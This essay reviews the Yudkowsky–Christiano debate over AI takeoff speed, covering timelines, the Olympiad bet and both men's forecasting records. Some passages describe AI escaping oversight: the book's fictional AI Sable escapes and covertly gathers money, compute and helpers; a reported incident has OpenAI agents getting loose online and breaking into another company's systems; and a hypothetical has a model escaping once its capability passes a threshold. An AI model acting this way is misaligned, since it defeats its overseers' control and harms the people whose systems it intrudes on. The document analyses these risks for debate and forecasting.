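Yudkowsky seems to have made no extended statement on what the 2025 Olympiad gold showed. He reacted much more strongly to the Riemann proof, which he called a canary for dangerously advanced AI.

### The argument in the 2025 book

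Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described the book's view of takeoff as one extreme of a spectrum. In her description, someone discovers how to build extreme superintelligence, probably at an unpredictable time. AI then goes rather suddenly from something like GPT-5 or GPT-6 to something that makes humans look like mice or ants, and it can have extreme effects on the physical world almost at once.

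The second part of the book's own story is slower. A company gives an AI called Sable a new way of thinking and sets it to work on unsolved mathematics. Sable escapes, then quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers before it becomes superintelligent. One company's AI suddenly becomes much more capable, and the rest of the world doesn't notice until very late. Economic statistics would show nothing unusual beforehand, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021.

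A month before the book came out, MIRI published *The Problem* (2025), in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that AI progress has no ceiling at human level. Once people automate a task, computers usually end up doing it far better than any person, passing quickly through the level of the best professionals. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They conclude that human-level general AI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence.

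The Go example supports the view that AI will improve quickly once it reaches the top human level. It is much weaker evidence that AI will reach that level quickly, since Go programs took more than three decades to reach professional level. Christiano had also accepted the main point in 2022, when he agreed that there are probably no strong technological hurdles around human level. He and MIRI disagree about how much change earlier AIs will already have caused.

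Bensinger and his co-authors were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They thought recent progress in machine learning had brought such AI within reach, but they did not say whether today's methods would be enough, so their view is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that AGI needs another big insight.

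Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since the book's publication in an anniversary post of the same title. They pointed to the hacking ability that Anthropic "stumbled upon" in Claude Mythos, and to the OpenAI agents that got loose on the internet and broke into another company's systems in July. These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their AIs and be surprised by their abilities, but weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because the AIs involved were successive products of a crowded industry.

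### Cotra and the others

Cotra's timelines have shortened. In her 2020 forecast, the median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to around 2040. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. This is a somewhat different milestone, so the dates aren't exactly comparable.

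Her view of takeoff is still close to Christiano's original one. She expects weaker AI to have spread through many industries by then and the world to be accelerating already. After that, she thinks AI could take a year or two to control enough robots to run the factories that make its own chips, though she is very unsure how hard that will be.

Cotra also thinks the wider argument has moved from timelines to takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she writes that even people who are fairly relaxed about AI risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years. They are relaxed because they expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. She describes a conference panel she was on, where about seven of the ten speakers thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can, while eight expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade.

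She suggests measuring takeoff by how much faster physical technology would improve if AI took over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries and robotics. If those fields made, for example, ten years of progress at the old pace every year, people would notice without agreeing on what superintelligence means. By this measure, Christiano and Yudkowsky are close to each other and far from many economists and investors.

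Richard Ngo seems to have sided mostly with Christiano in 2022. A comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* appears to be his, because it mentions "my debate with him". The commenter agrees with many of Christiano's points. He credits Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress but thinks Yudkowsky can't justify his level of confidence. He argues that if Yudkowsky understood the ideas well enough to be so sure, he wouldn't find them so hard to explain.

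In a June 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman described AI progress accelerating in the final stage of development, as AIs doing research improve both their software and the chips they run on. He had expected much the same in 2021. Karnofsky argued in June 2022 that an AI takeover wouldn't require superintelligence, because a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If he is right, even a takeoff that stalls at human level could be dangerous.

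People outside the debate still have widely differing timelines. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

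### Who has a track record?

In May 2022 Metaculus forecasters sharply shortened their timelines after a run of impressive new AI systems. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for moving in a direction he thought they should have seen coming years before. On 20 May the LessWrong user Jotto999 published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky claimed to be better than people whose forecasts anyone could check, though he had put hardly any forecasts of his own on record.

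One commenter answered the next day with a link to the Olympiad bet. Yudkowsky had also complained, in a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that people overlooked how many tests he had offered. He listed the very well-paid programmers, the $10 trillion model and the four-year doubling of world output, none of which has happened. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers either, and expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the risk from misaligned AI, so only the growth forecast really separated them.

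In June 2022, Christiano himself complained that Yudkowsky tended to name something that matters in the long run and then assert that it will matter soon. He said that because these predictions always apply to some later stage, no evidence seems to conflict with them, which makes Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess". He also mentioned that Yudkowsky had bet against physicists finding the Higgs boson and lost. Christiano argued that if twenty years of evidence really supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help him predict something, and he offered to forecast any question Yudkowsky chose.

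Yudkowsky's usual answer is that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. That is coherent, but it gives other people no reason to trust his prediction of the outcome. He has to persuade them by argument, and Christiano thought the published arguments were much too weak to justify Yudkowsky's confidence in them.

Jotto999's criticism was fair, and it also explains why the Olympiad result matters. Yudkowsky gave a probability and a deadline before the event, so he can claim one bit of evidence in his favor without anyone having to reconstruct what he meant. Christiano's record is better documented but far from complete.

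### How observers scored the debate

A LessWrong reviewer who reread both men's 2022 lists four years later was much more impressed by Christiano. Christiano had written that early transformative AI would learn from small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects with many humans involved at first. The reviewer thought this was a very good description of how companies trained and used AI in 2026, written when the best public language models were versions of GPT-3. Yudkowsky's warnings depended on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", so the reviewer found little in them that today's AI contradicts.

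Others who had followed the argument agreed for a simpler reason. One commenter had always found it implausible that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence within days or months before anyone saw anything remotely comparable. MIRI's supporters now say that such a fast takeoff was only a possibility they wanted to prepare for. The commenter replied that anyone relying on MIRI's writing would have made bad predictions anyway. Another reader defended MIRI by pointing to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky that explicitly left takeoff speed open.

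AI companies' revenue can be used to estimate how much the evidence favours Christiano. In 2023, a defender of slow takeoff suggested that fast-takeoff supporters should spread their expectations evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over how much AI would earn before growth exploded, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. That range spans six factors of ten. When revenue reached $1 billion without an explosion, it had passed two of the six, which left the fast view with two-thirds of its probability and favoured slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. By mid-2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic above $50 billion a year, the same method gives a factor of about 2.6, or 1.4 bits, which is more than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

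The calculation depends on a prediction that the fast side never made. A critic compared it to blaming the law of conservation of energy for failing to predict how fast tritium decays. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI can still forecast ordinary AI's revenue from the size of its markets, and translation alone was already a $60 billion industry. The critic is right that the even spread is arbitrary, but the revenue is evidence against the view that AI would stay a minor business until takeoff.

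The best argument for Yudkowsky's view is that the world still looks normal. In his essay, Christiano imagined powerful AI arriving in a world where crazy things were already happening and output might be growing by 50% a year. If superintelligence is only a year or a few years away, as Christiano now thinks it may be, it will arrive while the world economy is growing at its usual rate. One observer argued that anybody with such short timelines should call this a fast takeoff, whatever they think of the smooth graphs of AI progress.

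Yudkowsky's supporters can also point out that Christiano's forecasts of AI progress were nearly always too slow when they were wrong, whereas an unbiased forecaster should make mistakes in both directions. AI went further or faster than he forecast on the Olympiad gold, reasoning models, coding revenue and training efficiency. However, Yudkowsky had rarely given a competing number.

Steady progress is also poor reassurance if AI becomes dangerous once its ability passes a certain level. One reader of the 2026 review imagined AI ability rising by one unit a month, starting 50 units below the level at which an AI can escape control. For four years every model would look harmless and every safety method would seem to work. Then one of the next few models would escape, even though it improved on the previous model no more than earlier ones had. Christiano could accept this, since he has never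 claimed that smooth progress makes AI safe.

Another commenter who had argued with the reviewer put Christiano only slightly ahead, because he had lost the Olympiad bet and lowered his odds of a slow takeoff. That seems about right, judging by the forecasts the two men made.
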